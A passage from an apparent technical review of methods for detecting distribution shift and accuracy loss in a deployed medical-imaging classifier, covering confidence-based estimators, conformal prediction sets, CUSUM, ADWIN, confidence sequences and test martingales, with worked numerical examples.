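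Their preferred measure captures both. Put the probabilities for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes into a matrix $P$ with one row per input. The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and they scale it so that its maximum is 1:

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

With four inputs and two classes, the measure behaves as follows:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Scaled nuclear norm |
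|---|---|---|
| Two inputs certainly class 0, two certainly class 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four certainly class 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All four undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Deng and colleagues applied fixed models to many shifted versions of a dataset and measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and the true accuracy. Averaged over all their image benchmarks, $R^2$ was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for mean confidence. The gap was larger for some networks. On corrupted ImageNet images, for example, a ConvNeXt network had an $R^2$ of 0.967 with the nuclear norm and 0.409 with ATC. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm (0.985 against 0.975) on a set of more realistic corruptions based on the three-dimensional layout of each scene.

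These figures measure how well the scores track accuracy, not how large an estimate's error would be. A score that was 20 points too high on every dataset would still have an $R^2$ of 1. Turning the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line to labeled, shifted data, and a line fitted to corrupted images must also fit whatever shift comes next. In the paper's plots, newly collected photographs and sketches lay close to the line for corrupted images.

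The nuclear norm is also less suitable for hospital data than for a benchmark with equally common classes. Deng and colleagues found it reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but less reliable below that. Mean confidence and DoC were robust at every level of imbalance they tried. In screening, nearly all scans are healthy, so a correct classifier predicts one class almost all the time. If it started raising false alarms, its predictions would become more evenly spread.

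### Small average errors and missed alarms

Researchers usually compare estimators by their mean absolute error over many shifts. An estimator with a lower mean error can still be the worse alarm. Suppose the hospital wants an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%, and tests two estimators on ten shifts. True accuracy is 88% on nine of the shifts and 60% on the tenth.

| | Estimate on the nine mild shifts | Estimate on the severe shift | Mean absolute error | Alarm on the severe shift |
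|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 89% | 82% | 3.1 points | no |
| Estimator B | 83% | 65% | 5.0 points | yes |

A has the smaller average error and never raises an alarm. B is always 5 points off but fires exactly when it should.

Confidence-based estimators tend to resemble A. If a model loses $r$ points of confidence per point of accuracy, DoC overestimates accuracy by $(1-r)$ times the accuracy lost. If $r$ is 0.35, its estimate is 3 points too high after a loss of 5 points and 26 points too high after a loss of 40. Su and colleagues' results on new subtypes fit this pattern. From their figures, DoC would estimate accuracy at 72.5% on iNaturalist, where it was 63.6%, and at 67.7% on Nonliving-26, where it was 45.3%. ATC has no similarly simple formula, but its estimates were also furthest off on new subtypes. The estimators that Rosenfeld and Garg tested underestimated model error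 on most shifts.

The alarm would also miss the scanner change. If the hospital tolerates a 10-point loss, the alarm should fire when accuracy drops below 80%. The true loss is 15 points, but average confidence, DoC and ATC give accuracy estimates of 88%, 85% and 82%, so none of them would trigger the alarm.

The signals themselves did change clearly. An alarm on DoC is equivalent to an alarm on mean confidence, since the two differ by a constant. ATC counts low-scoring scans, as an OOD flag does, and that count rose from an expected 100 to 180, when chance variation is about 10. An alarm set to fire at an estimated loss of 4 points instead of 10 would have caught the scanner change with either DoC or ATC. It would also fire on shifts where the loss really is only 4 points, and the hospital can find out how common those are only by testing the alarm on labelled data from other scanners or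 sites.

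## Reading conformal prediction sets as a sign of shift

Conformal prediction produces prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The lists are often longer when the classifier's scores are spread across several classes, so a hospital could track their average length as another label-free signal.

### From scores to a prediction set

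The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and $n$ labelled calibration scans that played no part in training:

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when class $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the class.
2. Compute the score of the correct class for each calibration scan.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
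4. For a new scan, include every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 999 calibration scans and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class whose predicted probability is at least 0.15.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct class. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets out the rank argument behind the guarantee. If the new scan and the 999 calibration scans are exchangeable and no scores tie, the score of the new scan's correct class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. The set contains the correct class exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

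The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, because a poor one gets a higher cut-off and longer lists. But the new scans must be exchangeable with the calibration scans, and a new scanner breaks that condition. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. The true coverage of any one cut-off typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point with 999 calibration scans and by about three with 99.

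The same set can be written with conformal p-values, which compare a class's score with the calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

If 29 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the score for "cancer", the p-value of "cancer" is 0.03. The set contains the classes with p-values above 0.1, so it excludes "cancer". *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) uses the smallest p-value over the labels to test whether drift has affected a particular input. The hospital would instead look at the largest p-value to find scans that fit no known diagnosis. If the largest p-value is 0.1 or lower, the set is empty. Conformal martingales are running tests that combine p-values over time.

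### Uncertain inputs with empty sets

The same probabilities can give very different sets under different cut-offs:

| Probabilities | Cut-off 0.85 (classes with at least 0.15) | Cut-off 0.40 (classes with at least 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | one class | one class |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | three classes | no class |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, where the top class is wrong | one class, the wrong one | one class, the wrong one |

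A cut-off of 0.40 is normal for a good classifier that gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.60 on 90% of calibration scans. If half of its scans then change from the first row to the second, the mean set size falls from 1 to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.85, the same change would raise the mean from 1 to 2. An alarm should therefore respond to both rises and falls in mean set size. It should also track the shares of empty, single-class and larger sets, because an equal mix of empty sets and pairs also has a mean size of 1.

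Both directions occur in practice. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated cut-offs on ImageNet and applied them to ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. They also tried a cumulative score, which adds a class's probability to those of all more probable classes.

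| Network | Score | Mean set size, ImageNet → ImageNet-R | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | one minus probability | 2.05 → 3.37 | 90% → 50% |
| ViT-B (a Vision Transformer) | one minus probability | 1.19 → 0.95 | 90% → 58% |
| ViT-B | cumulative | 4.64 → 27.47 | 90% → 84% |
| DeiT-S (a smaller transformer) | cumulative | 90.53 → 73.53 | 90% → 85% |

Sets shrank under shift in two of these four rows, although Kasa and Taylor conclude that they grow. The cumulative score made the sets a much stronger signal for ViT-B but not for DeiT-S.

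An empty set never contains the correct class, so coverage cannot exceed the share of non-empty sets, which can be measured without labels. Han and colleagues applied a model that recognizes human actions to recordings from a different collection, and its mean set size was 0.72. At least 28% of the sets must therefore have been empty, so coverage was at most 72%, against a target of 90%. Actual coverage was 50%. This check cannot detect confident errors, because their sets contain one class as usual.

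### What coverage adds, and what it costs

Set size depends only on the model's probabilities, so overconfident probabilities make the sets too small. Coverage measures directly how often the sets contain the true label. In Kasa and Taylor's tests with the simpler score, ViT-B lost 28 points of accuracy and 32 points of coverage on ImageNet-R, and ResNet-50 lost 40 points of each. But measuring coverage requires labels, which could also be used to measure accuracy. The main reason to measure coverage as well is that staff who act on the sets need to know whether the sets are still reliable.

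Average coverage can be high even when coverage for one class is very low. Han and colleagues calibrated a classifier of household objects on clip art and tested it on photographs. Coverage averaged 98%, but it was 19% for the worst class. Setting a separate cut-off for each class, still using only clip art, raised worst-class coverage to 86% and roughly doubled the mean set size, from 1.6 to 3.3. On the action recordings, separate cut-offs changed almost nothing.

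### Eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested how differently one disruption can affect models trained on similar data. The eight tasks involve predicting details of business orders, such as payment terms. Each model combines many small decision trees. Lee trained the models on orders placed before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and compared coverage on the other half with coverage on later orders. The target coverage was 90%, and the coverage figures are averages over 50 models per task.

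| Predicted detail | Coverage, February–July → later | Change in entropy | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% → 13.7% | −1.98 | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% → 21.8% | −0.75 | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 83.6% → 12.4% | −1.27 | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% → 72.7% | +0.47 | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% → 83.7% | not reported | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92.0% → 81.4% | +0.18 | −8.7 |
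| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% → 87.0% | +0.36 | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% → 99.9% | +0.03 | −0.2 |

The loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. When Lee repeated the test entirely on orders from before the pandemic, no task lost more than 2 points. Three standard measures of change in the inputs flagged all eight tasks, but their rank correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. This is unsurprising because five of the tasks share the same input features, and a test that uses only those features cannot distinguish the sales-office model, which lost almost nothing, from the payment-terms model, which lost 77 points.

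Entropy fell in the three tasks where coverage collapsed, so an alarm triggered only by rising entropy would have missed them. An alarm triggered by a change in either direction might have caught them.

Lee describes these three models as confidently wrong, but their accuracy rose. The cumulative score may explain this. As Lee defines it, the set excludes even the most probable class if that class's probability alone exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.95, a correct prediction made with probability 0.97 gets an empty set and counts as a failure of coverage. Some of the collapse may therefore come from models that became more confident without making more errors. But calibration error rose in all three tasks, so some of the added confidence was probably unjustified. For an accuracy alarm, the safest conclusion is that coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

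Lee also proposes checking, before deployment, what share of a model's total feature importance belongs to its most important feature. Across 16 tasks in nine domains, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The idea is plausible because a model that relies on one input is vulnerable if that input changes. On the eight supply-chain tasks, however, the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for small neural networks, and with so few tasks neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

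### Auditing the sets with a few labels

A small labelled sample from the new scanner can repair the sets as well as test them. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) leave the old classifier unchanged and split the sample in two. They train an audit model on the first part to predict whether the old classifier is right. The audit model's inputs can include confidence, entropy, OOD scores and ensemble disagreement. They then calibrate the sets on the second part, using probabilities corrected by the audit model.

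The correction is simple with two classes. Suppose the old classifier gives "cancer" a probability of 0.97, but the audit model estimates a 0.60 chance that this prediction is correct. The corrected probabilities are 0.60 for "cancer" and 0.40 for the other class. With a cut-off of 0.85, the prediction set now contains both classes, where before the correction it contained only "cancer".

Zhou and colleagues used samples of 200 to 2,000 labelled tissue images, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal sets calibrated on the new labels reached 90% coverage overall but less than that on images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered those images more often and were about as short on average. Retraining the classifier on the same few labels gave longer sets that barely distinguished reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The audit model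 needs enough labels to learn from, and the guarantee holds only while new images resemble the labelled sample.

Guaranteeing coverage for every class takes more labels. Han and colleagues' procedure includes a class in every set until the sample contains enough examples of it. For 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence in all the cut-offs together, it needs at least 74 examples per class. By the same formula, a hospital with three classes would need 46 examples of each. If one class makes up 2% of scans, the hospital would have to label about 2,300 randomly chosen scans to find 46 examples of it.

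### Sets that adapt to the shift

Other methods adjust the sets during use. When covariate shift stays within the range of the source data, reweighting the calibration scores to match the new inputs restores coverage without new labels, but Gibbs and Candès caution that the weights must be known or estimated very accurately. The change in the cut-off also indicates how the inputs have shifted. If reweighting raises it from 0.85 to 0.93, the source labels imply that the new mix contains more hard scans. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses unlabelled data, and treats measuring the loss of coverage and reducing it as separate aims.

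Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, lengthen the sets when entropy is high. They take the 90th percentile of entropy over the new inputs and, if it exceeds 1, multiply every class probability by it, or by its square, before applying the old cut-off. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with the squared version:

| New images | Ordinary sets | Lengthened sets |
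|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 81% coverage, 2.5 classes | 91% coverage, 7.6 classes |
| ImageNet-R | 50% coverage, 3.4 classes | 72% coverage, 23.3 classes |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them) | 3% coverage, 3.4 classes | 27% coverage, 15.1 classes |

Ordinary sets had the same average length at 50% coverage as at 3%. The lengthened sets gave a clearer warning, but they were shorter on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R, even though coverage was far worse on ImageNet-A. The method would also do little for a three-class classifier, because its entropy cannot exceed 1.10 nats. Even squaring the entropy would lower the probability required for inclusion in the set only from 0.15 to 0.12.

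Gibbs and Candès use labels instead, and assume that each one arrives before the next prediction. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct class and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. Whatever the shift, the share of misses over $T$ cases differs from 10% by at most $181/T$, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

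This can hide a loss of accuracy from anyone who watches only coverage. If the new scanner doubles the share of misses to 20%, $\alpha_t$ starts to fall by about 0.05 per 100 scans. It might settle near 0.03, with longer lists. Coverage would be back at 90%, but a chart of $\alpha_t$ would still show the change.

Prediction sets can also become too large to use. In Lee's study, adaptive conformal inference recovered 72 points of coverage for sales groups, but its sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups. When Kasa and colleagues gradually corrupted ImageNet images, the methods that used labels to reach 90% coverage produced sets averaging 101 to 417 classes.

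Prediction sets can meet a long-run coverage target without being useful. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that listing every class 90% of the time and none 10% of the time meets the target on any data. They designed a method to perform well over every stretch of time as well as overall. But in Kasa and colleagues' gradual test, it averaged only 79% coverage, and its coverage over its worst stretch of 128 images was further from the target than that of an updated version of Gibbs and Candès's method.

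An adaptive method can also flag the shift explicitly. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a test that sums the coverage error since each possible starting point, divides it by the square root of the number of cases, and signals drift when the result passes a threshold. If sets miss 20 of 100 scans when 10 misses are expected, the result is 10/10 = 1, about three times the typical chance variation of 0.3. The method then recalibrates on recent data, which would hide the change in later sets if the drift signal had not recorded it. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method needs labels promptly. If diagnoses arrive a month late, a hospital's $\alpha_t$ still reflects last month's scans.

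## Turning scores into an alarm that runs over time

Many of the tests described so far judge a single batch. If a hospital runs one of these tests every week at a 5% false alarm rate, and the weeks are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show the effect with simulated coin tosses. They computed an ordinary lower limit on the chance of heads, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and updated it as the tosses came in. At any one sample size, the limit was wrong in about 10% of runs, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

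The simplest correction divides the allowed chance of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year at 5%, each of 52 weekly tests can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If monitoring has no end date, the shares must keep shrinking, for example to a half, a quarter and an eighth of the total. The tenth test's share would then be only 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that limits corrected in this way were much looser than limits designed for continuous checking, because the correction ignores how much data successive tests have in common.

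### Single weeks, moving averages and CUSUM

Suppose an OOD score flags an average of 50 of the hospital's 1,000 scans in a normal week, with a standard deviation of about 7. The simplest rule treats each week separately and fires when the count exceeds a fixed limit. A limit of 62 gives a false alarm rate of roughly 5% a week. Raising the limit to 71, three standard deviations above normal, cuts the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 7%. But if a shift raises the average count to 57, the alarm takes an average of 44 weeks to fire, compared with about four weeks at a limit of 62.

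A moving window averages the last few weeks. A four-week average has a standard deviation of only 3.5 flags, so the limit of three standard deviations drops to 60.5 and a small lasting rise is easier to detect. But the average responds more slowly to sudden shifts. If the count jumps to 74 and stays there, the single-week rule will probably fire in the first week. The four-week average reaches only 56 that week and passes its limit a week later.

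CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over the normal level instead. If $x_t$ is this week's count and $\mu$ the normal count, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

The allowance $k$ keeps the total near zero in normal weeks. The alarm fires when the total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, which SAS's *XCHART Statement* calls the decision interval. With $\mu = 50$, $k = 3.5$ and $h = 35$, weekly counts of 52, 60, 58, 49 and 61 give totals of 0, 6.5, 11, 6.5 and 14. A second total can track falls in the count. Bourazas explains in lecture slides that a rule based on a single week discards the recent history that reveals a small but persistent shift.

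The table gives the average number of weeks until each rule fires, treating the counts as independent and normally distributed.

| Average weekly flags | Single-week limit of 71 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no shift) | 740 | 930 |
| 57 | 44 | 10 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 71 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 78 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. A hospital can run both, but it will get somewhat more false alarms.

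CUSUM also accumulates any error in the assumed normal level. If the hospital set its flagging threshold from 2,000 source scans, a normal week could easily average 60 flags instead of 50. The total would then grow by 6.5 a week and pass 35 in about six weeks, although nothing had changed. Estimating the normal level from the first weeks of use avoids this, but then CUSUM can't detect a shift that was already present at launch.

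### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which spares the user from choosing a window length. ADWIN keeps recent scores in one window and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part with $n_0$ scores and a newer part with $n_1$. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a limit $\epsilon$, it signals a change and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. For scores between 0 and 1, the basic limit is

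$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

A smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms but later detection. With $\delta = 0.002$ and a year of normal scans in the window, ADWIN would need about 4,000 new scans, or four weeks, to detect the fall in mean confidence from 0.93 to 0.88. With a refined limit that uses the measured variance of the scores, it can detect the fall much sooner.

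The setting $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. With 1,000 steps a week, a limit of 0.002 per step would permit two false alarms a week. The real number is usually far lower because the formula is conservative, but the hospital can't predict a year's false alarms from the guarantee alone. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) write that current drift detectors, which typically track true errors, rarely miss a change but tend to raise many false alarms.

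After an alarm, ADWIN uses the new scans as its baseline, so staff who ignore the first alarm may not get a second, even if accuracy stays low.

### Feeding uncertainty to a detector

Margin density is an early method that needs no labels. It applies to support vector machines, classifiers that leave a margin on either side of the boundary between classes, and tracks the share of inputs that fall inside this margin. Like average thresholded confidence, it counts uncertain predictions.

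*Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called uncertainty drift detection. It passes each input through a network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout, computes the entropy of the average prediction, and feeds that to ADWIN. For models that predict a number, it uses the variance of 100 predictions instead. The paper compares the method with KSWIN, which tests each input feature for a change, on two synthetic datasets. Both contain harmful drifts and harmless ones that affect only the inputs.

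| Dataset | Detector | Average delay, in inputs | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | uncertainty | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | KSWIN | 66 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | uncertainty | 247 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | KSWIN | 50 | 11 | 0 |

The uncertainty alarm was slower but did not go off for the harmless drifts. Baier and colleagues tuned both detectors on validation data that contained one drift, and a hospital may not have such data. They also acknowledge that their method cannot detect a pure concept shift.

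Baier and colleagues used ten real datasets in which nobody knows exactly when drift occurred, so they retrained the model after each alarm and measured how well it predicted. On all ten, the model predicted better when retrainings were timed by uncertainty than when the same number were spaced evenly. On the eight classification datasets, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.09 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

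This measure partly reflects whether retraining helps, so a correct alarm can score badly. When Baier and colleagues ran ADWIN on the air-quality data with access to the true errors, it triggered 12 retrainings, and the predictions were worse than without retraining.

*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of test to compare five sources of entropy for ADWIN. These were a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three, a method called SWAG that samples networks from a distribution fitted during training, and ASH, which removes weak activations inside the network. Averaged over seven datasets, their Matthews coefficients were between 0.417 and 0.426. SWAG was much better calibrated than the others on nearly every dataset, but its alarms were not noticeably better. The ensemble had the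 lowest average and took more than twice as long to run as the plain network. Since the differences in detection were so small, a hospital might as well start with the entropy of the classifier it already has.

The study provides weaker evidence that the alarms were well timed. Retraining at even intervals clearly beat retraining on the SWAG alarm on two of the seven datasets and clearly lost on three. Winter and colleagues also used four values of ADWIN's sensitivity parameter $\delta$ across the seven datasets, from 0.1 to $10^{-20}$. If $\delta$ has to vary this much, its nominal meaning as a false alarm probability is little help in choosing it.

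*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents an index meant to detect drift before the error rate rises. The index is one minus the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on every scan, accuracy stays the same but the index rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The rise is a useful early warning if accuracy later falls, but otherwise it is a false alarm.

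Computing the index requires the correct label. Without labels, the closest substitute is one minus the confidence, which stays low when the classifier makes a confident error. The method also tests every possible cut in the recent data and uses the smallest p-value without correcting for the number of cuts. Lu and colleagues got their best results with very strict thresholds, such as $10^{-5}$. They take this as a sign of sensitivity, but strict thresholds may also have helped by offsetting the repeated testing.

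### Confidence sequences when labels arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and all the intervals are correct at once with a chosen probability. Staff can therefore check the interval after every new label without raising the false alarm rate above its target.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use this to monitor a model whose labels arrive at some point, possibly late or in batches:

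1. Compute an upper limit $U$ on the source error from held-out labelled data, with a probability of at most $\delta_S$ that it is too low.
2. As deployment labels arrive, update a lower limit $L_t$ on the deployment error. The probability that this limit is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated increase in error.

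A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the limits is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift.

In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 source examples put the upper limit on the source error about 2.5 points above the measured error. The same margin would put the hospital's upper limit at 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm fires once the lower limit on the new error passes 17.5%. The true error after the scanner change is 25%, so the alarm would probably fire after a few hundred labelled scans.

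They also tested the method on a network trained to read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Several distortions left the error within the tolerance. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find it the mildest change.

When the error can vary over time, the guarantee applies to the average error since monitoring began. This can make the alarm very slow. If the hospital's error is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 25 weeks to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test fires. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but the average time to the first one is at least $1/\delta$ steps, where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability of each test. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a new test each week, that is at least 100 weeks.

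### Counting inputs with a high estimated error

Amoukou and colleagues adapted this method for deployment without labels. They replace the true errors with the output of an error estimator, a second model that predicts how wrong the first one is on each input:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled data.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cut-off for the true error, above which an error counts as high, and a cut-off for the estimated error, above which the method flags an input. Choose the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping false flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags.
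3. In deployment, track the share of flagged inputs with a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the share of high errors inferred from the flags exceeds the source share by more than the tolerance.

For a classifier, a high error simply means a wrong prediction. The inference from flags to errors is then

$$P_t(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_t(\text{flagged, right}) \;\ge\; P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_s(\text{flagged, right})$$

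where $t$ stands for deployment data and $s$ for source data. The first inequality always holds. The second is the assumption behind the guarantee: averaged over the deployment so far, flagged inputs that the classifier gets right must be no more common than in the source data.

Suppose the estimator flags 80 of 1,000 source scans, and the classifier misreads 64 of those 80 and reads 16 correctly. After the scanner change, the estimator flags 200 of 1,000. If at most 16 of these are correct readings, at least 184 are errors, so the error rate must be at least 18.4%. The true rate is 25%, so the conclusion is correct. But if the new scanner had only made the images brighter and left the error rate at 10%, the same 200 flags would lead to the same conclusion and a false alarm.

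The assumption can fail even if the estimator works as well as before. If 20% of flags are still false, 200 flags include 40 correct readings instead of 16. The hospital would infer at least 184 flagged errors when there are only 160. The inferred error rate of 18.4% would still be below the true 25%, because the estimator also leaves many errors unflagged. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic tests.

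They also offer a more sensitive version, which compares the inferred flagged errors with the flagged errors in the source data. At the hospital, it would compare the 184 inferred flagged errors with the 64 flagged source errors, not with all 100 source errors. Its guarantee covers only flagged errors, which can increase while total errors stay the same if errors move from unflagged to flagged inputs.

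The estimator doesn't have to predict errors accurately as long as it tends to rank large errors above small ones. On four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags still caught 40% to 90% of the high errors. Across thousands of simulated shifts in these datasets, the more sensitive version had a power of 0.83, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the mean estimated error instead gave a power of 0.67, with 41% of alarms false.

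Amoukou and colleagues also tested the method on real differences between places and years, using US census data. They trained models on one state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018.

| Method | Power | Share of alarms that were false | Average delay, in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting flagged inputs | 0.48 | 1.9% | 427 |
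| Mean estimated error | 0.01 | 19% | 1,645 |

Counting was far better but still missed half of the harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts may have raised error only slightly, because any increase counted as harmful. The 1.9% also depends on how many of the shifts were harmful. If nine in ten were, only about 10% of the alarms from a method that fired at random would be false.

Amoukou and colleagues point out that any score correlated with error could replace the learned estimator. For example, the hospital could flag scans with low-confidence readings. The guarantee would then depend on the assumption that correct readings with low confidence do not become more common.

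### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each new conformal p-value, which ranks the new input's score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If unusual inputs become more common, small p-values become more frequent and the money grows. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn 1 unit into 111.

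Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck. If $M_t$ is the money at time $t$, then in a fair game

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time}) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 units. The gambler's expected money cannot exceed the initial 1 unit, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever firing if nothing changes, however often the hospital checks it.

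The martingale tests whether the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated slow label shifts and found that martingales behaved similarly whether or not the shift was harmful. The martingales consistently detected only sharp shifts. A martingale's value can also fall again as shifted data accumulate and come to look normal. If the shift is present from the first observation and the martingale compares new data only with earlier deployment data, it has no change to detect.

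### Adapting to mild shifts

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, modify the martingale so that mild covariate shift does not trigger an alarm. WATCH runs two martingales:

1. The first uses only the inputs and bets on how far each one is from its nearest neighbours.
2. When its money passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It uses the result to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs.
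3. The second martingale bets on p-values computed with these weights. It needs the true labels, and only this martingale raises the alarm.
4. If both martingales have grown, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the second has grown, the likely cause is a concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues used data from a medical spending survey to simulate a harmless change in the inputs after 500 observations. An ordinary martingale raised alarms even though its prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before the change. WATCH raised no alarms and narrowed its intervals.

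WATCH and the ordinary martingale were also tested on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness. When the change was slight and more than half of the images were unaltered, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH did not raise one at medium severity either, but it did at the highest severity, with 30% of the images unaltered.

The table gives the average number of labelled observations between a concept shift and each method's alarm. All three methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

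| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was no faster than the ordinary martingale, so its speed advantage over Podkopaev and Ramdas's method comes from betting on p-values, not from the weights, which serve to avoid needless alarms. The advantage nearly disappeared on two of the datasets when Prinster and colleagues used versions that control the average time to a false alarm. The delays were 102, 156 and 143 for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

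Prinster and colleagues later corrected the general theorem behind WATCH, which had left out a condition on how new observations may depend on earlier ones. They write that this condition always holds in the covariate shift setting they tested, so the correction does not affect their practical results.

A shift that WATCH can adapt to may still reduce accuracy. For example, accuracy falls if the only remaining patients are from a group on which the model makes more errors. If the weights are correct, they match the calibration examples to that group, so the p-values look normal and WATCH raises no alarm. Its prediction sets may get larger, so the hospital should also track their size.

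### Guarantees on scores and guarantees on errors

All these guarantees limit false alarms, but they define a false alarm differently.

| Alarm | Labels needed in deployment | The guarantee limits alarms raised while |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN on entropy | no | mean entropy stays the same |
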